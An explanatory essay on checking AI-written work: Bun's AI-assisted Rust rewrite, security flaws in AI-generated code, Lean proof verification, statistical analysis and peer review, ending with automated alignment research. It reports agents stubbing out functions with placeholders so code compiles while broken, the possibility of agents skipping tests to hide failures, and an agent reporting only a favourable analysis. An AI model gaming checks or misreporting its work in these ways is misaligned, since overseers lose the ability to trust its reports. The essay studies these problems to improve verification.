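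When Sumner saw the same fault repeatedly, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. At one stage he asked the agents to get the code to compile, and they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with placeholders. The code then compiled but did not do what it was supposed to do. Someone who looked only at the compiler's results would have seen steady progress.

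An AI reviewer caught a fault in how Bun closed a connection. Bun called another piece of software to close it, then released the connection's memory immediately. The other software would finish closing the connection a moment later, so it would have used the memory after its release and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, and the reviewer saw only the diff. Finding the fault required knowing how the other software worked, which the changed lines didn't explain.

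Much of the remaining checking relied on the test suite. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. At an early stage 972 test files failed, but by the time Sumner merged the code, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were running, because an agent could have hidden failures by skipping them.

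A few tests failed because the new version was better. One checked that Bun gave an error when it read a file with data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory for this and read the file without an error.

The old Zig program was the most valuable standard for checking the Rust code, because it showed what a piece of code should do whenever that was unclear. Users could also compare the two versions. Prisma, a database company, describes a test in which the old version leaked memory running the same script as the new one.

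### What the checks missed

By July 8, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions (faults that the old version didn't have) and had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, not counting any still undiscovered.

| What differed | Old Zig version | New Rust version | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check with a necessary step inside it | Always ran the step | Left out both in the version for users | Live page updates failed in some React projects |
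| Text data with an odd number of bytes | Ignored the last byte | Stopped the program | Reading certain text crashed Bun |
| Size of a block for storing file names | 2,048 | 64, a placeholder | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it |
| Colour markers in displayed text | Processed before inserting the text | Processed afterwards | A stray "r" appeared after package names |

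In the first case, the Zig and Rust lines look almost identical, so comparing them helps only a reader who knows that Rust removes this kind of check from release builds. The fault also didn't occur in debug builds.

The storage fault was easier to see. A comment beside the number 64 called it a placeholder, but nobody replaced it before the merge, and evidently no test used enough file names to reach the limit. The lower limit also exposed a counting mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code, so comparing the two versions could not have revealed it.

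In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asked why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million new lines. The regressions in the merged code support his objection, since they got past the whole suite. But the tests only had to detect differences between the new version and the old one, not find every bug in Bun. Many of the old bugs were also memory faults, which the compiler could rule out in most of the new code without any tests. Kelley calls the new code unreviewed, which is too strong, although no person could have read all of it in the time.

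Users don't seem to have had many problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

More faults were found after the first stable release, Bun 1.4. The notes for a September update, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), list at least eight fixes for regressions that appeared in 1.4.0. One regression made some web requests time out too early, and another broke part of a popular 3D graphics library. Some of these faults may have come from the translation and others from the many features Bun added in the same version.

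The conditions for checking Bun's Rust rewrite were unusually good. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely argues that repeating the project requires an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust test suite. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. A newcomer supervising the same agents would have had the tests and the old code, but would have been less likely to notice when a translation looked wrong.

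### Software with no old version

New software has no earlier version to check its behaviour against. When the Rust version of Bun crashed on an odd number of bytes, the developers could see that the Zig version ignored the last byte and restore that behaviour. In a new program, somebody has to decide whether to ignore the byte, report an error or ask the user. If the agent makes that decision without mentioning it, the reviewer may not realise there was a choice.

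Developers can check some new software against an older program's tests or results. Version 1.4 of Bun passes 1,517 more tests from the test suite of Node.js, an older program that does much the same job. A company with a new payroll program can run last year's data through it and compare the results with the payslips it issued. This works only where the new program is supposed to match something that already exists, so the company can't use last year's payslips to check whether a new bonus scheme works as intended.

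Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people underrate the Bun project when they call it easy on the grounds that the agents had an old version to compare against. He argues that AI can produce very complex software and refine it until it works, as long as someone directs the AI properly and builds a system to verify the software. He may well be right, but Bun's developers had years to build their tests before the translation began. A team starting a new program must first decide what the program should do, and then build the verification system as well as the program.

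*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even adds time, on mature codebases. None of the studies it reviews was designed to test this. Each kind of code is easier to check in one way. A new program has few distant files for a change to break and few old conventions for it to violate, so one person may be able to understand all of it. A mature program has many more of both, but it also has tests and established behaviour to compare a change against.

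Although Bun is a mature codebase, the translation saved a great deal of time because it was meant to leave Bun's behaviour almost unchanged. If a developer adds a feature to the same codebase, the old version can help show that the feature hasn't broken anything else, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the feature does what its users need.

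## Finding security flaws

A program with a security flaw often does everything its users want. For example, a staff website might let employees buy extra days of holiday, multiplying the number of days by a daily price and deducting the result from their pay. Tests with one, three and ten days would all pass, even if the code never checks that the number is above zero. An employee who asked to buy minus five days would then have money added to their pay.

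Users tend to run into ordinary bugs and complain. But hardly anyone using a website normally would enter a negative number, so a security flaw triggered by one could last for years, and an employee who discovered it might prefer to keep quiet. To find it, a reviewer has to ask what the program would do with a request that makes no sense.

The claim that a program is secure is also universal, since it covers every input anyone could send. If a program has ten flaws and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten is about 11% (0.8¹⁰), assuming the misses are unrelated. Catching eight of ten would be a good result for ordinary bugs, and it helps with security flaws too, but an attacker may need only one of the two that remain.

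### How many flaws reviewers find

To measure how often reviewers catch flaws, researchers need code with flaws they already know about. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues used the holiday flaw in a 2021 experiment, reported in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, with 146 people, most of them software developers. Participants reviewed a change of about 140 lines without knowing that the study was about security. Of these, 66 saw code that lacked the check on the number of days, and the other 80 saw a version with SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which a program trusts a user's text when it builds a database command.

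Fifty-two of the 80 reviewers (65%) reported the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) reported the missing check. Both flaws come from trusting the user's input, and both are simple to fix. Many of the reviewers who caught the SQL injection said that it was a common flaw or that they had seen it before. A reviewer's record on well-known flaws may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will find a flaw specific to one program.

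Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed that the program accepted negative days, only seven now noticed, so 45 of the 66 never did.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half of the participants found. Those who found it were not clearly more likely to find the security flaw, so being good at general code review may not be enough.

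In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly gave 150 people different instructions to test the effect of asking for a security review. The code had two flaws. It could write users' private details into an error log, and it protected passwords with an outdated method.

| Instructions | Found the error log flaw | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
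| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved detection, but checklists added no statistically clear benefit. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but the eightfold increase was in the odds of detection. The share of reviewers who found the outdated method roughly tripled.

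The instruction still reduces the number of reviewers a team needs from ten to three, for a 90% chance that at least one of them notices the outdated method. This assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently. In practice they share gaps in knowledge, so a real team would probably need more.

Even people hired to look for security flaws miss many of them. In a 2013 experiment, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the developers with the best catch rates may have found more because they were more willing to report possible flaws.

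### Reviewing with an AI assistant

In the best-known early experiment on AI assistants and security, from 2022, Perry and colleagues studied 47 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure (recounted in Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026, *Helpful or Harmful?*). That assistant is several generations out of date, and later experiments have had mixed results.

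Biolo and colleagues ran a small pilot in which eight PhD students repaired flawed programs with and without GPT-4o mini. Hidden tests checked whether the repairs had removed the flaws. Eight of the 16 repairs made with AI passed all the security tests, compared with seven of the 16 made without it. Two repairs made without AI, and none made with it, worked normally but were still insecure. The sample is far too small to show that the assistant helped, but there was no sign of the harm that Perry and colleagues found.

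In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied what professional software engineers do when nobody mentions security. They interviewed 15 engineers and watched them write code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers asked for secure code in their first request, including some who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. In 14 coding sessions, only two engineers caught security problems that weren't mentioned in the task.

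The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the assistant made anyone less careful. But the results resemble those of Braz and colleagues, whose reviewers also overlooked flaws that many of them could find when asked to look for them. People who review AI-written code could give themselves the same instruction by reading the code twice, first to check whether it works and then to look for what a hostile user could do with it.

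### How often AI-written code is flawed

Published estimates of the share of AI-written code with a security flaw range from about one in eight to nearly three in four. Much of the difference comes from what researchers asked for and what they counted.

The easiest way to count flaws is with a scanner, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known flaws. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) ran two scanners on programs written by four Claude models. A stronger method is to attack the finished program. A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, though a program that withstands the attack may still have others. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports the results of such attacks on programs from BaxBench, a set of tasks in which AI models write server software.

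*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) also used attacks, but on code that agents added to real projects. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) combined pattern matching with a solver, a program that searches mathematically for an input that makes a calculation go wrong.

| Source | Code | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
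|---|---|---|---|
| Surikov | Python programs for 26 tasks that invite flaws | A finding from either scanner | 46% to 69%, depending on the model |
| *Beyond Passing Tests*, on BaxBench | Server programs that worked correctly | A successful attack | About half |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Missing parts of C and C++ projects | Code that didn't compile, or crashed on an input known to trigger the flaw | 9% or 58%, depending on the surrounding code |
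| Blain and Noiseux | 3,500 programs from seven models, for security-sensitive requests | A suspicious pattern or a solver's proof | 55.8%, including about 30% with a proof |

The highest estimate is from *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which found at least one flaw in over 73% of the snippets it tested. Seven tools generated the snippets, for tasks representing the 25 most dangerous types of weakness. Six of the tools had rates of 85% to 90%, so the seventh must have produced very few flawed snippets, and the combined rate is a poor guide to any one tool.

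At the other extreme, Surikov cites an analysis of public code that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of Python files attributed to AI. That code is closer to what people ask for every day, but many of the files may do nothing that affects security, and the figure excludes flaws the analysis couldn't detect.

Most of the studies had no human comparison, so these rates don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 samples and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-written ones. The models it tested, such as DeepSeek-Coder, are now old, and Sun and colleagues note that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities.

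Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a model's flaw rate varies with the surrounding code. They gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled and survived the known attack 91% of the time when the similar code was secure, but only 42% when it wasn't. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35 percentage points. Reviewers should therefore be more suspicious of new code in a project with a history of security problems, even if the agent has done well elsewhere.

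Asking AI agents for secure code helps, but it can also create more to check. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 400 web applications, half of them from prompts that included a paragraph of security requirements. Adding the paragraph cut scanner findings by about a third but roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications used, and each package can have flaws of its own. High-severity findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, while high-severity warnings about packages rose.

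Repairs need checking too. When Surikov had the models fix their programs, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a type of scanner finding that the original program didn't have.

### Models that recognise their own flaws

Blain and Noiseux also tested whether models could recognise flaws in their own code. They took 89 programs in which the solver had proved a flaw, all from an earlier trial with 50 requests and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then asked the model that had written each program to review its security. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs (79%) as vulnerable.

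Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models contain knowledge of these flaws but fail to use it when writing code. The experiment exaggerates this apparent generation–verification gap within a single model. All 89 programs were included because the model had failed to write them securely, so any catch rate above zero would make it look better at checking code than at producing it.

The models also never reviewed a secure program, so their false alarm rate is unknown. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its programs as vulnerable, and GPT-4o identified 12 of 18. Mistral Large's score could mean that it was an excellent reviewer or that it tended to call programs vulnerable whether or not they were.

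The proofs also have limits. Blain and Noiseux ran seven of the flawed programs, and six failed as predicted. But the solver's example for memory calculations assumes 32-bit arithmetic, and some of those calculations would not go wrong on a 64-bit computer, so a model that called such a program safe might have been right about the computers most people use.

Newer models give a similar result on harder code. Sun and colleagues asked agents to review code in which the agents had just introduced a known vulnerability, and the agents identified it 69.9% of the time. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. That explanation fits the experiment's main result, although models' explanations of their own choices aren't always reliable.

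One likely reason for the difference is that an agent writing code has to make it work and fit the project, while a reviewer can concentrate on one question. Telling a model to write securely may not give it the same focus. In Blain and Noiseux's trial, explicit security instructions reduced the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Andročec's much larger reduction came from newer agents and a detailed list of requirements.

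A separate security review is still worth requesting, because a user can ask for one in a single sentence. In the earlier trial, 90 of 250 programs had a proven flaw. A review that caught 79% of them would miss about 19, or 8% of all the programs. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how many sound programs the review would also reject.

### What a clean report is worth

A reported flaw is quick to confirm if it comes with a working demonstration. But when a reviewer reports no flaws of a certain kind, the value of that report depends on how many such flaws the reviewer would have caught.

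Blain and Noiseux ran two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on all 250 programs from the earlier trial. The scanners flagged 19 programs, including only two of the 90 with a proven flaw. Of the 231 that passed, 88 (38%) had a proven flaw, compared with 36% of the whole set. Passing the scan was therefore no evidence that a program was free of these flaws.

Four other tools caught none of the remaining 88. But Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the winning tool, and many of the proven flaws were arithmetic errors that the rival scanners are not designed to detect. A clean scan is stronger evidence about the flaws a scanner looks for than about other flaws, and users can find out what it looks for before relying on the result.

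It can be just as hard to rule out that a flaw is severe. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). OpenAI said the firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the flaws, according to *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026).

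One of the flaws was already known. Greig traces its history to 2024, when PHP had its first external security audit in several years. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, because the options risked breaking existing software or creating new problems. They also knew of no way for an attacker to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted until an outside review by AI companies drew serious attention to both flaws in August 2026.

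The fixes covered four versions of PHP, the oldest of which was released in December 2022. If the flaws were in that version from the start, the flawed code had been public for nearly four years by the time of the audit.

People had found the 2024 flaw but underestimated it. The team knew of no way to do serious harm with it, but that was only weak evidence that nobody could, since such a claim covers every possible attack. A safe demonstration of the worst outcome would probably have ended the debate much sooner.

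*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but it is hard to confirm because attackers who knew about a flaw would have tried to keep it secret, and OpenAI benefits from the claim.

### The cost of false reports

AI also makes it easy to report flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. He closed it after six years because worthless AI-written reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time, according to Michels and colleagues' account of a talk he gave in 2026. In the same talk, he praised AI for helping skilled users find deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools had missed.

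False reports take a lot of time to check because the maintainer has to work out that the problem can't occur. A real report that includes a demonstration may take ten minutes to confirm, while a false one that describes a plausible problem in a complicated part of the program could take two hours to dismiss. If one report in 20 is real, the maintainer would spend ten minutes on the real one and 38 hours on the others. Writing a false report with AI might take a few minutes.

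Scanners can cause the same problem without any outside reporters. Scans of Andročec's 400 applications produced 6,721 findings after 832 probable false alarms were removed. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could use any of them, and about 61% were low severity or informational. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,120 hours, or more than half a working year. Biolo and colleagues cite a field study in which only 18% of alerts were useful.

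Maintainers could refuse to read any report that doesn't include a working demonstration. The person reporting the flaw would then do much of the work, and invented flaws would rarely get through. But a rule that required proof of serious harm would also have excluded the PHP flaw in 2024. Maintainers can avoid that by reading reports with demonstrations first and the rest when they have time.

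## Checking research claims

Mathematicians make universal claims too, and readers have traditionally checked them by following the whole proof. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected proof ran to more than 500 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column.

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one. Writing one used to take experts a long time, but AI systems can now do it in days. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about the length of time waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI had a formal version the next day and published both proofs on October 26 alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A formal version of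 Helfgott's proof passed the computer check in November, 13 years after he announced it.

### What a proof checker does

Most of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. For example, stating in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even requires a definition of "even". The statement becomes: for all integers m and n, if m = a + a and n = b + b for some integers a and b, then m + n = c + c for some integer c. The proof can use a + b as c. It then has to show that (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b), which follows from the rules for reordering and regrouping a sum.

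Lean turns the proof into one long expression that records which rule each step uses and what it applies the rule to. A small program called the kernel then goes through the expression. At each step, it checks that the rule applies to the objects given, such as integers for a rule about integers, and works out what follows. The kernel accepts the proof only if the final conclusion matches the statement being proved. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, even one a human reader would have accepted.

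A step can also cite an earlier theorem, as long as the kernel has checked that theorem. The chain of citations ends in axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. An author could cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part, or by writing `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so anyone who asks for the list can easily spot both tricks.

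The kernel's check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that a mistake by the AI model can make the check fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a false statement. A bug in the kernel could, so careful checkers run the same proof through several kernels written by different people.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what a thorough check involves. The axis of a spinning globe stays in place, which makes it an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. A closed subspace contains every point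 its members get arbitrarily close to. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted an operator, constructed by Claude, that has no closed invariant subspace besides those two.

The auditors rebuilt the proof from Anthropic's 3,753 lines of Lean. It relies on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items, most of them from existing libraries, and on no axioms beyond the standard three. Three kernels, each written in a different programming language, accepted it. The auditors also ran tests that should fail. When they removed one axiom from the permitted list, the kernel they tried rejected the proof. When they deleted the word "closed" from the problem, which makes the result false, the proof no longer compiled. The result also settles a dispute by contradicting two papers from 2023, which each claimed that every such operator has a closed invariant subspace.

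The same check works on proofs that nobody could read. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted it, and no human had read it when Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) appeared on November 30.

### Proofs of a different statement

Eigner and colleagues separate three things in any check. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what the software runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is the software's output, such as "proof accepted". A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact matches the claim.

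An AI system translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean might write "prime" where the text has "odd". Both sentences are true, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives this example and describes another error that is harder to notice. Lean's usual way of writing "the smallest number in this set" gives 0 when the set is empty. If a paper defined a quantity this way and the quantity didn't exist, the Lean version would still compile, with 0 in its place.

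Mismatches between formal statements and papers' claims are fairly common. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Novaknown later reported that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem their paper claimed. OpenAI's formal refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow some searches must be, also covers a weaker theorem than the company announced, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The weaker theorem is true and could still be important.

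Lean can also accept a proof that reaches the right statement by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would have thought the original was sound.

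Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs the formal statement to match the paper's, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate in other work also needs the argument to match.

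Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Like the halting problem, this result concerns every possible text, so a particular statement may still be easy to compare with its translation. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof from September 2026 has about 13 million lines, but someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true can compare just that one line, and the definitions behind it, with its formal version, because the kernel checks the proof.

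A textbook is much harder, because every definition and theorem has to match the original. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a Lean user who went through them couldn't find an accurate one. Translation has improved quickly since then. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with several large formalisations by the start-up Axiom Math, including one of a huge textbook on algebraic geometry.

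A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new, so somebody has to search the literature to check. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of 32 turned out to be in earlier papers.

### The right calculation on the wrong people

Statistical software also leaves a gap between what a report claims and what the analysis shows. Suppose an AI-written report claims that people assigned to a new programme were more likely to quit smoking than people assigned to the usual one. Each group had 100 people, but 40 dropped out of the new programme and 10 dropped out of the usual one. The agent's script excluded the dropouts, so its result doesn't cover everyone the claim is about.

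| People counted | New programme | Usual programme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who finished | 27 of 60 quit (45%) | 22 of 90 quit (24%) | about 0.01 |
| Everyone assigned, with dropouts counted as still smoking | 27 of 100 quit (27%) | 22 of 100 quit (22%) | about 0.4 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the programmes worked equally well. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The script's p-value is well below that, but the claim was about everyone assigned to the programmes, and for them the difference could well be due to chance. People who are struggling to quit are probably more likely to drop out, so excluding dropouts makes the programme with more of them look more effective than it was.

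Running the analysis again in another statistics package would give the same p-value of 0.01, because the arithmetic was correct. Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one item of data and running the script again. Changing a dropout's record from "still smoking" to "quit" would leave the p-value the same, which would show that the script ignores dropouts. The auditors of Claude's counterexample did much the same when they deleted "closed".

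The next table adapts their comparison of what different tools can establish.

| Tool | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to compare with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement and its definitions |
| Algebra software | A formula holds under certain assumptions | The assumptions, and whether the check covered every case or a few examples |
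| Statistics software | The numbers are right for this data and this test | Who is in the data, which test the paper promised, and how many comparisons it made |
| Simulation software | The model's equations have this approximate solution | The equations, starting values and units |

Sometimes only the author can say what a claim was meant to be. Eigner and colleagues ran their system on the claim that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or 0.3679 to four places, so the system tested two readings. It refuted that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. This demonstration used only two short claims, so it can't show how many mismatches the method would catch in real papers. The same AI model also wrote the code for every tool, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time.

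### What the report leaves out

A reader of an empirical paper sees the analysis the researcher chose, but usually not the ones the researcher tried and dropped. Suppose an AI agent studies a treatment that does nothing and tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent reports only a significant one, every number in the report may be correct, and even a careful reader couldn't detect the problem from the report alone.

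A user can ask for the agent's logs, which would show the other 19 analyses. A user can also require the agent to commit to an analysis before it sees any results, as Eigner and colleagues do in their statistics tool. Neither step helps if the measurements are bad. For example, a user can't tell from a spreadsheet of temperatures whether the thermometer was reading two degrees too high.

To check whether a reported effect is real, somebody has to collect new data, and the answer will still be uncertain. Researchers often plan a repeat study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Such a study would fail to confirm 20% of true findings, which is its false alarm rate. A false finding would pass about 2.5% of the time, by producing a significant result in the same direction, so the catch rate is about 97.5%.

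### What peer reviewers notice

Journals check a paper by sending it to a few experts, who read it and comment but rarely repeat the experiments. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the medical journal *BMJ* added eight weaknesses to a paper to measure how many reviewers would notice. The 221 reviewers who sent back a report mentioned two on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a clear difference.

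In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment with 607 of the journal's reviewers. The researchers used three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it had little effect.

A reviewer who finds 2.6 of nine errors catches 29% of them. Three such reviewers would together find nearly two thirds of the errors if their misses were unrelated, but probably fewer in practice. The share of flawed papers they catch may be higher than the share of errors. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed that the researchers assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

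Researchers can now use formal proofs to count naturally occurring errors in published mathematics. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. All were minor and correctable. Referees may have missed them because they reasonably spent their limited time checking whether the main argument worked.

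There is much less evidence about AI-written papers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The company's staff found citation errors in the system's work, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author. Three papers are too few to estimate a catch rate, and workshops generally accept weaker papers than the main conference. The reviewers also had no planted errors to find, so a good score could simply mean that the paper was decent.

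### Faults that only an insider sees

Experts who do the same job are more likely to spot weak work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had models attempt tasks that its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more work than most benchmarks, which often include only tasks that are easy to grade. In that round, published in October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

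In November, a second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

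On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A fact-checker could check every line of such a report and find no errors. A reader has to know the field to see that a proposed project has been done before, and know the data to see that the most interesting result is given too little prominence. If the analysis stopped at the first approach, it will look complete to readers who haven't tried another.

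The models also rated their own output above better human work, so having them grade themselves would not have solved the problem. Epoch's results reflect one organisation's standards, and a less demanding employer might have accepted some of the reports. But a user without Epoch's experience couldn't knowingly choose to accept a weaker report, because it would look much the same as a strong one.

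### When experts disagree about what counts as good

Epoch could compare the models' work with what its own staff would have produced. In conceptual research, though, experts may not agree on what a good answer looks like. For example, they might disagree about the argument that an AI system that passes today's honesty tests will stay honest when it is far more capable. One expert might accept it because earlier models behaved consistently as they improved. Another might reject it because none of the tests covered a situation where the system could benefit from lying and nobody could find out. The argument provides no artefact that a tool could run to settle the disagreement.

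This matters for the plan by Leike and others to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could evaluate that research well enough. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating it safely, but he also considers failure plausible.

Carlsmith's optimism rests on the parts of the field that people can check with experiments or formal methods. If an AI system proposes a way to detect lies in language models, for example, researchers can train a model to lie about certain topics and see whether the method catches it. AI systems could do a huge amount of this work, and Carlsmith wants to use the results to make conceptual research safer to automate. Experiments could show which ways of supervising an AI system reveal bad arguments. They could also show whether a system that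 reasons honestly where people can check it also does so where they can't. People would then have some evidence about the process that produced an argument, even if they couldn't judge the argument itself.

In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith adds that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism. People still have to interpret the experiments, for instance by noticing which of two measurements is closer to what they care about. He doesn't expect alignment research to be as easy to automate as other fields, and in another comment he says that problems with evaluation give some reason to expect alignment to be harder.

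*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. This could happen on tasks that have no clear criterion and on which human judgment is "systematically flawed". Adding reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but if they all lean the same way, a larger panel will just be more confident in the wrong answer.

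One such task is deciding what a test result means. Researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how relevant the results are to the system they are worried about, and that judgment can be wrong even if the experiment is flawless.

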